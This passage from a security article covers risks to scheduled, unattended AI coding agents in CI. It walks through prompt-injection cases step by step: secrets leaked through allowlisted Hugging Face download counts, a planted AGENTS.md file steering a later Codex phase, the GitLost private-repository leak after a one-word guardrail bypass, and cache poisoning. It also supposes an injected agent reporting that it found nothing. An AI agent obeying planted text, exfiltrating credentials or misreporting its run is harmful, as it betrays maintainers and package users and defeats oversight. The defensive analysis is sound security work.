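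A team can choose a maintained server, fix its version and still run different code each night. Corelight, a network-security company, found that one server set to a fixed release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Its configuration never changed, but 23 of its 69 packages did, including the one that handles encryption. The launcher fixed only the server's own version and fetched the current versions of the other packages each time it rebuilt the server. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that for 23 of them, the recommended installation could change in this way. The 35 weren't a random sample, so the share may differ among other servers.

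On Corelight's workstation, the launcher usually reused a saved copy. A fresh CI runner generally has no saved copy unless the workflow restores one, so the nightly job could fetch new server code on every run. That code would run in the same environment as the engineer's token.

Corelight solved the problem on five servers by also freezing the exact contents of every dependency. The servers' packages never changed across 457 starts over two weeks. But Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* notes that 40 of one frozen server's packages were already older than the versions available that day. Someone has to keep reviewing and updating a frozen server, or it will accumulate known flaws.

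### How authorization developed from 2024 to 2026

MCP launched without rules for authorization, so each developer had to invent their own. Later revisions use OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The client first contacts the MCP server without an access token. The server rejects the request and points the client to an authorization server, a separate service that handles logins. A browser opens, the user approves certain permissions, and the client receives a token to send with every later request.

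| Revision | Main change in authorization |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | No rules |
| March 26, 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 18, 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 25, 2025 | Clients can request further permissions as they need them |
| July 28, 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply names it, and must not reuse login credentials with another |

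The rule about naming a server is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the changelog published in June (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, writes that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in themselves.

Under the current rules, an MCP server must reject any token that an authorization server issued for a different server, so a dishonest server can't take the token it receives from the nightly job and use it on an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), binding tokens this way works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability".

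A server also must not pass the client's token to another service. If it needs data from GitHub, it has to use a separate token from GitHub's authorization server. Otherwise one token would work in two places, and GitHub could mistake the MCP server's requests for the client's own. When this ban first appeared, peteski22 (2025) complained that the protocol gave developers no standard way to obtain the second token, so even official servers couldn't comply. The current specification describes how a server can obtain one, but doesn't limit what that token permits.

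Teams can lose these protections by using a personal access token, which GitHub's remote server accepts in place of a token from the login flow. A personal access token also works with the rest of GitHub.

The November 2025 change lets a client start with few permissions and request more as needed, which the protocol calls step-up authorization. If a token lacks a permission, the server should refuse the call and list what it needs. The client then requests a new token that combines the old permissions with the new ones, and the user approves it. This supports least privilege at the start of a session, but the token's permissions can only grow as the session continues. If the user lets an agent delete a file, an injected instruction can use the same permission later in the session.

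WorkOS's *MCP* points out that step-up doesn't check whether a person is still present either. If a user gave an agent administrator access three hours ago, the agent can still delete a database, and the server has no standard way to ask for a new confirmation. Software also may not handle step-up properly. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* tested the protocol's official TypeScript example client with different permissions for each tool and concluded that the problem wasn't solved yet.

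The July 2026 revision introduced a new risk when it removed sessions, which used to link a series of requests. A server that needs to remember earlier calls now gives the client a handle, a piece of text that the model includes in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker who uses prompt injection to read or plant a handle has, in effect, a credential. This is true if the server checks only the handle, but a stolen handle is useless to anyone else if the server also checks that it belongs to the user whose token came with the request.

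### What the protocol leaves to the developer

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a developer can publish a server that accepts requests from anyone and still comply with the protocol. Kale cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026, though he doesn't say how many required a login.

For developers who do use it, the rules cover how a client obtains a token and which server may accept it. They don't limit what a token permits, so a server can comply while offering one broad permission for all its tools. DEV Community notes that the protocol also doesn't enforce sandboxing, audit logs or checks on tool definitions. The token rules would not have prevented the Invariant Labs attack, because the agent used a valid token with the right server.

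MCP's authorization rules mostly don't apply to local servers, because those servers take whatever credentials are in their environment. The nightly job's server is local, so it has gained almost nothing from nearly two years of improvements to MCP authorization.

### Consent when no user is present

The standard login flow needs a person to approve access in a browser, so in an unattended scheduled run it "breaks down when there's no user present", according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The protocol has an extension for this case, called OAuth Client Credentials, which lets a program log in with its own secret or key and receive a token for itself instead of for a user.

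Support for the client credentials flow has been inconsistent. McAdams (2025) explains in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* that the first authorization text mentioned it, but later revisions dropped it and left no guidance for automated jobs. The extension restores it outside the core protocol. According to Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing such connections, the extension is still a draft, and the protocol's support table lists no client that implements it. The official Python and TypeScript SDKs include the code for it, so a team that writes its own agent can use it.

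The extension lets a job log in, but nobody reviews what the job requests at run time, so an administrator has to choose its permissions beforehand. If the job then needs more permissions, the protocol lets it either request them or stop. Stopping is safer for the nightly job, because an injected instruction may be the reason it needs more.

A team could instead log in once by hand and store a refresh token, which the job exchanges for a new access token each night. The authorization server doesn't have to issue refresh tokens. If it does, it must replace the token after each use for programs that can't keep a secret of their own. A fresh runner would then have to save the replacement before shutting down, so the job would need permission to change its own stored secrets.

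These complications make a personal access token tempting. GitHub's documentation for its agentic workflows describes running the GitHub MCP server in a container on the runner, with such a token in an environment variable. This setup works every night without a browser login, but it lacks the short lifetimes and server-specific tokens that OAuth can provide.

### What GitHub's server lets a team restrict

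GitHub's MCP server has several settings that reduce what an agent can do or read.

| Setting | What it does | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Toolsets and single tools | Offers only the groups of tools, or individual tools, that the team chooses | Which repositories those tools can reach |
| Read-only mode | Removes every writing tool, including any the team requested by name | Reading private data, and writing with the token outside the server |
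| Lockdown mode | Withholds certain text in public repositories from people who can't push code there | Text from collaborators, text in private repositories, and most other tools |
| Content filtering, on by default | Removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests | Instructions in visible text |

By default, the server offers five toolsets, which include tools for changing repositories, issues and pull requests. When GitHub (2025) let teams select individual tools, it mainly promoted the space this saves in the model's input, where three to ten tools could take up 60–90% less than the default toolsets. Offering fewer tools also means fewer descriptions that could mislead the model. But none of the four settings limits access to particular repositories, so a server that offers only a file-reading tool can still read every private file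 the token covers.

Read-only mode would have stopped the pull request in the Invariant Labs case, but the agent would still have read the private repositories. If it also had a shell or another server, it could have sent the data out through that.

GitHub introduced lockdown mode in December 2025, about six months after Invariant Labs published its attack. With the mode on, the server checks whether the author of an issue or pull request can push code to the repository. If the author can't, the server returns an error instead of the text. It also filters out comments and reviews by people without push access.

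Lockdown mode should block many attacks by strangers, but GitHub lists only two tools that it affects: the ones that read a single issue or pull request and its discussion. Other tools can return text that outsiders have influenced, such as job logs and commit messages. Invariant Labs says its agent encountered the planted text when it requested the repository's list of issues, and the tool for listing issues isn't one of the two. Lockdown mode, as GitHub documents it, might therefore not have stopped that attack.

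The nightly job needs bug reports from users who can't push code. If the team had the agent read issues through the server with lockdown mode on, the agent would lose those reports.

The version lookup is easier to restrict. The team can use a fine-grained, read-only token for the sibling repositories and a server that offers only the file-reading tool. If the agent found that token, it would gain almost nothing by using it directly. GitHub's agentic workflows also route MCP calls through a gateway, which can keep the token away from the agent. But the agent could still read private files in the sibling repositories and leak them in the public pull request that the job opens every night.

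## What changes when the run is scheduled and nobody is watching?

When the nightly job runs at two in the morning, no developer is watching who could stop it from pasting private code into its pull request. The team, or whoever chose the harness's defaults, has to decide in advance everything a developer would otherwise decide during the session, without knowing what the agent will have read by then.

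### Permission prompts with nobody to answer

In an interactive session, the harness typically pauses before a risky tool call and asks the developer. In an unattended run, it has to approve the call, refuse it, or pass the decision to another model. Google's GitHub action for Gemini CLI ran in a mode that approved every call, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on a security talk from August 2026. Anthropic's action for Claude Code approved calls to the tools on a list.

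Refusing everything that isn't on a list is the safest choice, but it is slow to set up. If the nightly agent needs a command that isn't listed, the run fails, and somebody has to find the failure in the morning, add the command and wait another night. After a few nights of this, approving everything becomes tempting. A team can shorten the setup by running the job several times during the day on a copy of the repository, with no valuable credentials, and recording the calls it makes.

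The copy should run in the same unattended mode as the real job, because a harness may apply different checks in each mode. Backslash Security found such differences in Codex CLI between interactive mode and exec, the unattended mode that OpenAI's own GitHub action uses. A harness that blocks a dangerous command when a developer tries out a task interactively may not block it in the scheduled run.

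Approvals that a developer gave at the keyboard can also apply in an unattended run. Claude Code saves permanent approvals in the project's folder, and Cybernews reports that developers have also committed files of automatic approvals for GitHub Copilot. Anthropic tries to keep its file out of repositories by adding it to an ignore list on the developer's machine, but that list isn't copied with the project. If a scheduled run loads such a file, an approval that a developer gave quickly months ago still applies while the agent reads text from strangers.

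### What GitHub's schedule trigger decides

The nightly workflow runs from the default branch. It gets every secret it refers to and the token permissions set by the workflow file or the repository's default. GitHub does not withhold any of these secrets or reduce these permissions, because no outsider started the run.

A nightly run has advantages over starting an agent on every issue or pull request. Strangers can't make the job run on demand, so an attacker whose attempt fails must wait a day to try again. They also can't change the job's workflow or the project's AGENTS.md file by proposing a pull request, because the job uses the version the team has accepted. The agent still reads issues and web pages, but its instruction files come from people with write access, unless something else on the runner alters them first.

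In a public repository, anyone can read the schedule in the workflow file, and GitHub runs the job at roughly that time, so an attacker can predict when the agent will run. If the job is set for two o'clock, the attacker can change a web page shortly before then and restore it afterwards, so that the agent reads a version no maintainer sees. Saving a copy of everything the agent fetched would let the team check later what it read. Adding a random delay would force the attacker to leave the malicious text up for longer, but it wouldn't stop an attacker willing to leave it up permanently.

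Safeguards that depend on who started the run are poorly suited to scheduled runs. Anthropic's action automatically removed secrets from the environment of shell commands if people without write access could start the workflow. Nobody without write access can start a scheduled run, so such a rule would treat the nightly job as trusted, even though it reads the same issues as a job that strangers can start. The team therefore has to turn on the protection manually.

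The job's stored credentials must exist before the run and remain valid between runs. If the nightly job takes 20 minutes, it needs its registry token for about 1.4% of the day, but anyone who steals the token can use it all day. Any other workflow that refers to the same secret can also leak it between runs. GitHub creates the job token only when the job starts, which is another reason to prefer it to a stored token wherever it is sufficient.

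### A day's text in one input

A scheduled agent reads whatever has accumulated since its last run, often in one input, whereas an agent triggered by each new issue reads that issue in its own run. Reading the items together lets one planted text affect how the agent handles all of them, though it doesn't change the agent's yearly chance of encountering a hidden attack. The harness can avoid this by starting a new input for each item and keeping one item's output out of the next item's input, but this requires more model calls.

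A scheduled agent also gives the attacker repeated attempts. The nightly job reads all open issues, so a planted issue that fails on Monday gets another chance on Tuesday. If the agent had an independent 2% chance of obeying it each night, the chance of it obeying at least once in 30 nights would be about 45%. The attempts aren't really independent because the planted text stays the same, so the true figure is probably lower, but the surrounding issues change every night and could affect the result. A job can keep a record of the items it has handled and skip them unless somebody edits them. The agent shouldn't be able to write to that record, or an injected instruction could make it mark a genuine security report as handled.

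### Novee's tests on three vendors

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, which builds penetration-testing agents, looked for weaknesses in what unattended harnesses approve by default. He attacked agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories, in the configurations the companies shipped, so that the results could not be blamed on customer error. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and showed the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August.

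New issues or comments started these agents, not a clock as in the nightly job, but the tests still apply to scheduled runs because nobody approved the agents' actions in either case. In Help Net Security, Meged says that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" and that the flaws were in how each harness decided what to trust. One part of the harness labelled something safe, and another part acted on that label with more authority than the first part's check accounted for.

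### Three rounds with Claude Code

Anthropic's action has two modes. In one, the team writes the prompt and chooses the tools. In the other, someone mentions Claude on an issue and Anthropic's defaults determine what runs without approval. Meged attacked the second mode three times in about three months.

The defaults originally let the agent read and write files and run some Git commands. Twenty-three checks searched each command for signs of injection, such as characters that attach a second command to the first. One of the approved Git commands could start another program, but nothing in its text looked suspicious. When the harness ran that command, Git ran the program, which could then send the job's token, the model API key and every other workflow secret out of the runner.

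Anthropic responded by removing most shell access. Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read files. A second, shorter list confined reading commands to the project's folder but omitted some of these commands, so the agent could read files elsewhere on the runner. Anthropic replied that it had never intended this limit as a security barrier, but would be interested in a way to extract data. Meged then read the secrets and published them through an option that copies every tool result into the job's summary, and Anthropic closed that route.

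In the third round the agent could still read the secrets but seemed to have no way to send them out. Its web tool needed permission to visit unfamiliar sites, but could fetch pages from about 98 approved ones without it, so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often others download them. Meged had the agent fetch pages he controlled there, then worked out the secret one character at a time from changes in their public download counts.

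Claude Code had approved the site by name alone, so it accepted every page there, including an attacker's. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record, classifies the flaw partly as an overly permissive list. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected, so a team that moved to version 2.1.128 to fix the file-reading flaw Microsoft found was still exposed to this one.

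An egress allowlist that included Hugging Face would also have let these requests through. A team writing such a list needs to consider whether strangers can publish pages on each site and learn anything from the traffic to them. Leaking a 40-character token takes 40 fetches, so a limit on fetches per run would hinder the attack. But an attacker could spread the fetches over several nights if the secret stayed the same.

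Meged objects that when a company pays for each bypass separately, it can consider each one fixed while the underlying weakness remains. His three rounds support this objection, although fixing a known hole is still worth doing. If Anthropic doesn't regard limits on reading as a barrier, a team has to assume that the agent can read anything on the runner.

### Folders that Gemini CLI trusted automatically

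Gemini CLI can load settings and environment variables from files in its working folder. A hostile settings file can be dangerous, so the program distinguishes trusted folders from untrusted ones. A developer who is present can decide whether to trust a folder. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, which reproduces Google's advisory, says that earlier versions trusted the folder automatically in headless mode, Google's name for a run without a user.

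An outsider who could get a settings file into the folder, for instance through a pull request that the workflow copied onto the runner, could therefore run commands on the machine. The commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started, according to Novee, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The harness also loaded the file before the model had read anything, so neither the sandbox nor the model's judgement could stop the attack.

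Google's advisory also covers a failure in the list of permitted tools. Meged demonstrated it on Google's own repository, where an agent sorted every new issue. The configuration permitted two commands, but the harness checked the list when it registered the tools and didn't restrict what ran later. Google had removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran commands, but the process that launched it still had them, as in the Copilot attack. By opening one issue, a stranger could obtain the secrets and push changes to a repository with over 100,000 stars. Help Net Security reports that Meged used the settings Google recommended for workflows with untrusted input.

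*CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and the GitHub action before 0.1.22 as affected. The Hacker News also lists preview versions before 0.40.0-preview.3. Google published its advisory in April 2026, but the flaw didn't receive a CVE until June, so scanners that search by CVE could not have reported it for weeks after the fix came out. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

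Google's remedy was to stop trusting folders automatically in headless runs. Teams now have to review their workflows and configure trust by hand, and some existing jobs may stop working until they do. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured this kind of fail-safe default. But if a team marks a folder as permanently trusted, a later commit can change the folder's settings without anyone reconsidering whether to trust it.

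### Instructions left for the second Codex phase

OpenAI ran Codex in a single two-phase job to find duplicate issues. The first phase read an issue and classified it. Ordinary code checked the classification, and the second phase then used a GitHub token to apply a label. OpenAI had separated the agent that read a stranger's text from the agent that held the credential, which is sound practice.

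Both phases ran in the same folder, however. An attacker's issue could lead the first agent to write an AGENTS.md file there. The check passed because it examined only the classification, and the second agent loaded the file as its own instructions. According to the notes on the talk, OpenAI gave the first agent no tools, but the notes don't explain how it still wrote a file. Presumably it kept some ability to write that OpenAI hadn't thought of as a tool.

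OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs, each with its own copy of the repository, and made the sandbox read-only. Accounts of one further change differ. According to the notes, OpenAI added AGENTS.md to the files its sandbox protects, while Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, writes that OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input. Other teams get the protection by updating if OpenAI changed the sandbox, but they have to redesign their own workflows if it changed only the documentation.

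| Harness | What it treated as safe | Affected versions | The vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Every page on an approved site | 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 | Three rounds of patches |
| Gemini CLI | The folder in which an unattended run starts | Before 0.39.1, and before 0.1.22 for the GitHub action | No automatic trust in headless runs |
| Codex, in OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow | An instruction file written by the earlier phase | No version range, since the fault was in the workflow | Separate jobs, separate copies and a read-only sandbox |

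### How much the Novee results show

The vendors' patches and the public records confirm that the flaws existed. Like most demonstrations, these don't include success rates, so they don't show how often a current model would follow the planted text. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of the flaws. But SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports Novee's finding that over 100 public repositories use similar configurations, and correcting the vendor's original workflow doesn't update existing copies.

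Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to fix first. The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-54316, scored 6.0 out of 10, which counts as medium. The Gemini flaw, CVE-2026-12537, scored 10.0 on the current scale and 7.8 on an older one. The Gemini flaw was broader because it let an attacker run code, but either flaw could expose a team's credentials. The Claude Code score is based on a serious loss of secrets and no effect on any other system, which is wrong if one of the secrets is a token that can publish packages.

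Meged recommends listing everything a product labels safe, read-only or approved, then finding which component acts on each label and with what authority. He also advises teams to check the defaults in the product itself, since the documentation may not mention them. For the nightly job, the list would include the package versions labelled pinned, the web tool's approved sites, and the project folder, which the harness trusts even after the test suite has run a new package's code in it.

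### What survives until the next night

The Codex attack crossed from one phase to another within a single job. A fresh runner each night keeps an attacker from using a file left on disk to affect the next run, but other things persist between runs.

| What lasts | How an attacker's text or code can return | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| A cache of downloaded packages | A later job restores the altered files and runs them | Give the agent's job a cache that no other job reads |
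| Merged changes | An altered instruction file becomes part of the default branch | Require a separate review for instruction files |
| Comments and pull requests the agent wrote | The next run treats them as its own reliable notes | Handle them as outside text |
| Memory files and handoff notes | The harness loads them at the start of a run | Discard them, or let a person edit them |
| The disk of a self-hosted runner or a developer's computer | Files and settings remain where the agent left them | Use a fresh machine |

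Memory files can also carry secrets from one run to the next. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found exposed secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and handoff notes on GitHub. If an agent records a password one night so that it can finish the task the next, it creates a stored credential that nobody knows to revoke.

The first row of the table describes what reportedly went wrong at Cline, where an issue's title could steer the agent that sorted issues. In Khan's account, as Willison summarises it, the sorting job held no publishing tokens, but it shared a package cache with the nightly release job, which did hold them. Code that the sorting agent installed could alter the cache, and the release job would later load the altered files while it had access to the publishing tokens.

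According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, somebody then stole Cline's token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in February 2026. The thief published version 2.3.0 of the cline package with an unauthorised AI agent inside, and it stayed available for about eight hours. The page relies on a news report that cites the security researcher RyotaK, so these details are third-hand. They also don't establish that the thief used the cache. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) states that before he published, attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes.

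Whichever route the thief took, Khan's account shows that a job's own credentials are not enough to judge its risk. If a job that reads strangers' text can write to storage that another job trusts, an attacker can reach the second job's credentials. The nightly team would gain little by moving its publishing token to a separate job, as the previous sections recommend, if that job restored a cache from the agent's run. A release job can download its packages afresh each time, which takes a few minutes longer and depends on the registry serving untampered packages, but not on the agent.

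### Finding out in the morning

If an attack succeeds at 2 a.m. and the first maintainer looks at 9 a.m., the attacker has seven hours. If it succeeds at the same hour on Saturday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker has 55 hours. The job token expires soon after the theft in either case, but the registry token and the engineer's classic token don't. An attacker can use that time to publish a package, copy private repositories and remove the evidence.

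Running the job at nine in the morning would remove most of this delay, and the updates can wait until then. Teams mostly choose the night out of habit or because the machines are cheaper or less busy. A maintainer who is at work when the job runs still won't watch each call, but can respond to an alert. Useful triggers for an alert include a request to an unlisted address, a new version in the package registry, and a run that ends without a pull request when updates are available. The component that sends the alerts should run outside the agent's machine so that the agent can't switch it off.

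Some products make it easy to overlook a bad run. O'Reilly, in an article on agents that run in loops, describes the scheduled automations in OpenAI's Codex app, for which the user chooses a project, a prompt and a schedule. OpenAI uses them for daily issue triage and for summarising failed tests. The app sends runs with findings to a triage inbox and automatically archives the rest, so users have less to read. But an injected instruction could tell the agent to carry out an attack and report that it found nothing, and the app would then put the run in the archive, where few people look. A team could read a random sample of archived runs, or archive a run only if the harness's own log shows that the agent made no unusual calls.

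### Where scheduled agents run

Codex automations work either on the developer's current copy of the project or on a separate working copy in the background. A separate copy protects unfinished edits, but the agent still runs on the same computer. Unless the sandbox prevents it, the agent may be able to reach the developer's keys, saved logins and other projects, and any changes it makes there remain after the run. The team's CI runner has fewer of these and is discarded after the job.

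Claude Code's GitHub action runs on such a runner. By default it uses the Claude GitHub App's token, so GitHub attributes its changes to the app rather than an engineer. An ordinary Actions job has open network access, and the harness's list of approved sites restricts only the web tool. A shell command the agent runs, or a package the test suite loads, can therefore connect to sites that aren't on the list.

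GitHub's agentic workflows have narrower defaults, with an egress allowlist, a gateway for MCP calls and a separate component that carries out the agent's proposed changes. Ordinary jobs may eventually get some of these protections. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that in March 2026 GitHub published plans for an egress firewall in Actions and for secrets that teams can restrict more narrowly.

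## What does read-only access prevent, and what does it leave open?

GitHub's agentic workflows give the agent only read permissions by default, and a separate job carries out the changes it proposes. GitHub says this limits the damage if an agent misbehaves and helps defend against prompt injection. But an agent that can't write anywhere can still disclose what it reads. The term "read-only" can describe a token, a tool list or a file system, so a team that restricts one of these may leave the others unrestricted.

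### Three kinds of read-only access

Each kind would stop different actions in the nightly job.

| What is read-only | What it stops in the nightly job | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Pushed code, altered workflows, edited releases and published packages | Changes to files on the runner |
| The tool list | Calls to the writing tools that the team removed | The same changes through the shell, with any token that can write |
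| The file system | Altered instruction files, tests and caches on the runner | Changes on GitHub, with any token that can write |

Read-only tokens protect the repository best, because GitHub and the package registry reject changes no matter which program requests them. They don't protect the runner, where an agent that holds only such tokens can still rewrite AGENTS.md in the project's folder. A later step with a stronger token may then load that file. The attack on OpenAI's two-phase Codex job worked this way.

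A read-only file system would have blocked that attack, but it doesn't protect the repository. GitHub lets programs create commits and releases through web requests, so an agent with a token that has write access can change the project without altering any file on the runner. The nightly job can't use a fully read-only file system because the agent has to edit the dependency files, but the team can make everything outside the working copy read-only.

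Read permissions on GitHub also don't limit what a run can do elsewhere. A workflow needs the "id-token: write" permission to request a short-lived token for a cloud provider. Despite its name, this permission can't change the repository. The cloud account's settings determine what the resulting token can do, so a workflow with read-only access to all of its code may still be able to delete a production server. When a team compiles an agentic workflow with this permission, GitHub's compiler only prints a reminder to check the cloud account's settings.

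### How a read-only agent leaks data

Fetching a web page counts as reading, but the request also sends the page's address to the server. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add private text to the address, whoever runs the server can read that text in its log. Willison lists an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in tiny type on a web page led the model to collect credentials and code and send them out by having a browser visit a malicious site.

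Images can carry data out in the same way. Dataconomy (2025) describes an attack on Copilot Chat, which answers developers' questions about code. When a developer asked about a pull request containing hidden instructions, the assistant searched the private repositories the developer could read. GitHub normally stops its pages from sending data to outside sites, but the attack got around this by using GitHub's own image proxy.

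An egress allowlist gives less protection when the agent has to read release notes, because the list must include the packages' websites. Whoever controls one of those sites can plant instructions there and read whatever the agent sends in its requests to the site. The team could close this route by having an ordinary script download the pages before the agent starts, so that the agent never chooses which addresses to request.

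Agents can also leak data through the places where they normally post their work. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and that the screenshots included billing records.

A leak is harder to undo than most unwanted changes, because the team can revert a bad commit but can't retrieve a file that strangers have copied. Human review also works better against bad code than against leaks. A maintainer can reject the nightly agent's harmful code in the morning before anyone merges it, but any private text the agent copied into the pull request will have been public since two o'clock.

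### GitLost

On July 6, 2026, Noma Security published an attack in which an agent with read-only access leaked a private file. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test of GitHub's agentic workflows, which let a team write a job's instructions in ordinary language. Whenever someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

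1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It resembled a sales executive's notes after a customer meeting, but one item asked for a file from a private repository.
2. The issue was assigned to someone, which started the workflow.
3. The agent treated the issue as its task and fetched the README files of one public and one private repository.
4. The agent proposed a comment containing both files, and the workflow posted it on the public issue.

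Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes, and the private README held only a title and a few words. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the issue also targeted a third repository, a public one with no README. The researchers tried several variations before one worked, and the demonstration gives no success rate.

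The second step is an obstacle for an attacker because a stranger normally can't assign issues in someone else's repository and would have to wait for a maintainer or an automation to do it. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned this issue, whereas MCP Directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi says that the attack also worked with other triggers, and some workflows start as soon as anyone opens an issue.

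#### Where the cross-repository access came from

The workflow file granted only read access to code, issues and pull requests, and GitHub's MCP server ran in read-only mode. The leak can't have come through the job token, because that token works only in the repository that contains the workflow. MCP Directory concluded from the published workflow files that the researchers had configured a separate credential with broader access. Developers who commented on the demonstration said this was a personal access token that the researchers had created manually. Levi lists the broader access among the workflow's settings but doesn't name the credential that provided it.

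GitHub's defaults would have prevented the leak, because an agent holding only the job token could not have read the private file, however the model interpreted the issue. Making the access read-only did not prevent it, because the attacker only needed the agent to read one file and post one permitted comment.

GitHub also had guardrails against such leaks, and the researchers got past them by adding one word that made the request look like a continuation of the task. Accounts differ on which guardrail failed. Expert Insights describes a refusal by GitHub Copilot, while MCP Directory attributes the failure to a separate job that scans proposed output. The workflow file reproduced by MCP Directory names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, so Expert Insights is probably wrong about Copilot. Levi writes that the model reframed its output instead of refusing, which suggests that the extra word changed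 the model's response. If the scanning job ran, it missed the leak too. The rule for posting comments limited the agent to one comment but allowed any text in it.

#### GitHub's response and the dispute over blame

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added the note and hadn't answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Later accounts by Forkast and by the security vendor Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, report that GitHub did update its documentation, though Kiteworks doesn't say what changed. Forkast reports no public statement or advisory from GitHub, and no CVE.

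Many developers denied that GitHub had a vulnerability. They argued that the researchers gave an agent access to private repositories and then let the public ask it questions. One commenter pointed out that GitHub's documentation already tells teams to grant access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the weakness it demonstrates, and expects that some organisations use similarly broad tokens for convenience.

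A team can easily repeat the mistake that critics rightly blame for the leak. The engineer's classic token in the nightly job gives the agent the same access. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra argues that making a repository private only ever set an organisational boundary, which held while every reader was a human employee.

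GitLost also shows why filtering out instructions would be difficult. The workflow existed to answer issues, so a question about a file was a normal request, and the only problem was that the person asking had no right to see the answer. A Hacker News user quoted by MCP Directory suggests giving such an agent only permissions that its user also has. An agent that answers the public could then read only public files, and a tricked model couldn't reveal anything the attacker couldn't already see.

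### Two rules for judging combinations

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Like the agent in the Invariant Labs attack, the GitLost workflow had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of harm and closely resembles Microsoft's advice for workflows. In one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally.

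If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't operate autonomously and its actions require human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The table applies both rules to four versions of the nightly job. In all four, the agent reads release notes and issues by strangers.

| Version | Private data or sensitive systems | Ways to send data out or change things | Lethal trifecta? | Within the Rule of Two? |
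|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the team's first setup | Every repository the engineer can reach, and the package registry | Any website, and several writing tokens | Yes | No |
| Read-only: the same reach, but no token can write | Every repository the engineer can reach | Any website, and the text of the pull request | Yes | No |
| Public-only: reads no private data, but can write to its own repository | The project's code, if the team considers it sensitive | Any website, and changes to the project | No | Only if the project doesn't count as a sensitive system |
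| Sealed: reads three private repositories without network access, and leaves a private report | Three sibling repositories | None | No | Yes |

In the read-only version, a separate component opens the pull request, but the agent writes the text and can still leak a private file in it. Making the tokens read-only removes the risk of tampered releases and altered workflows, but the agent still breaks both rules.

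The public-only and sealed versions need a proxy on another machine to hold the model API key, since that key is private data too. The sealed version also needs a script to download the release notes, issues and candidate packages before the agent starts. A maintainer then has to read the report and open the pull request by hand, which uses up some of the time the job was meant to save.

Meta's rule also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It could read the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. The nightly agent could fetch release notes, then disconnect before reading the sibling repositories. Any planted instructions would remain in its input, so its report would still have to stay private.

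The team could also try to exclude untrusted text. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only data that a filter has traced to trusted authors. This approach doesn't suit the nightly job, which needs release notes written by strangers.

### What the rules miss

Neither rule reliably catches sabotage. In the public-only version, an attacker could steer the agent into adding a malicious package to the project, which would harm the project's users without disclosing anything. Willison's rule doesn't cover this case because it concerns data theft. Meta's rule covers it only if the team decides that its own public code is a sensitive system. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. In NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, Codex added a hidden delay to the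 program even though it had no internet access.

Meta's text qualifies the rule more than its diagram does. Meta says that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it. It also says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and supplements least privilege instead of replacing it.

Both rules also treat each property as either present or absent. An agent that can read three version numbers in a private repository has access to private data, and so does one that can read every file in the organisation. A team that can't remove a property can still greatly reduce the harm by narrowing it, but the agent would count as having that property under both rules.

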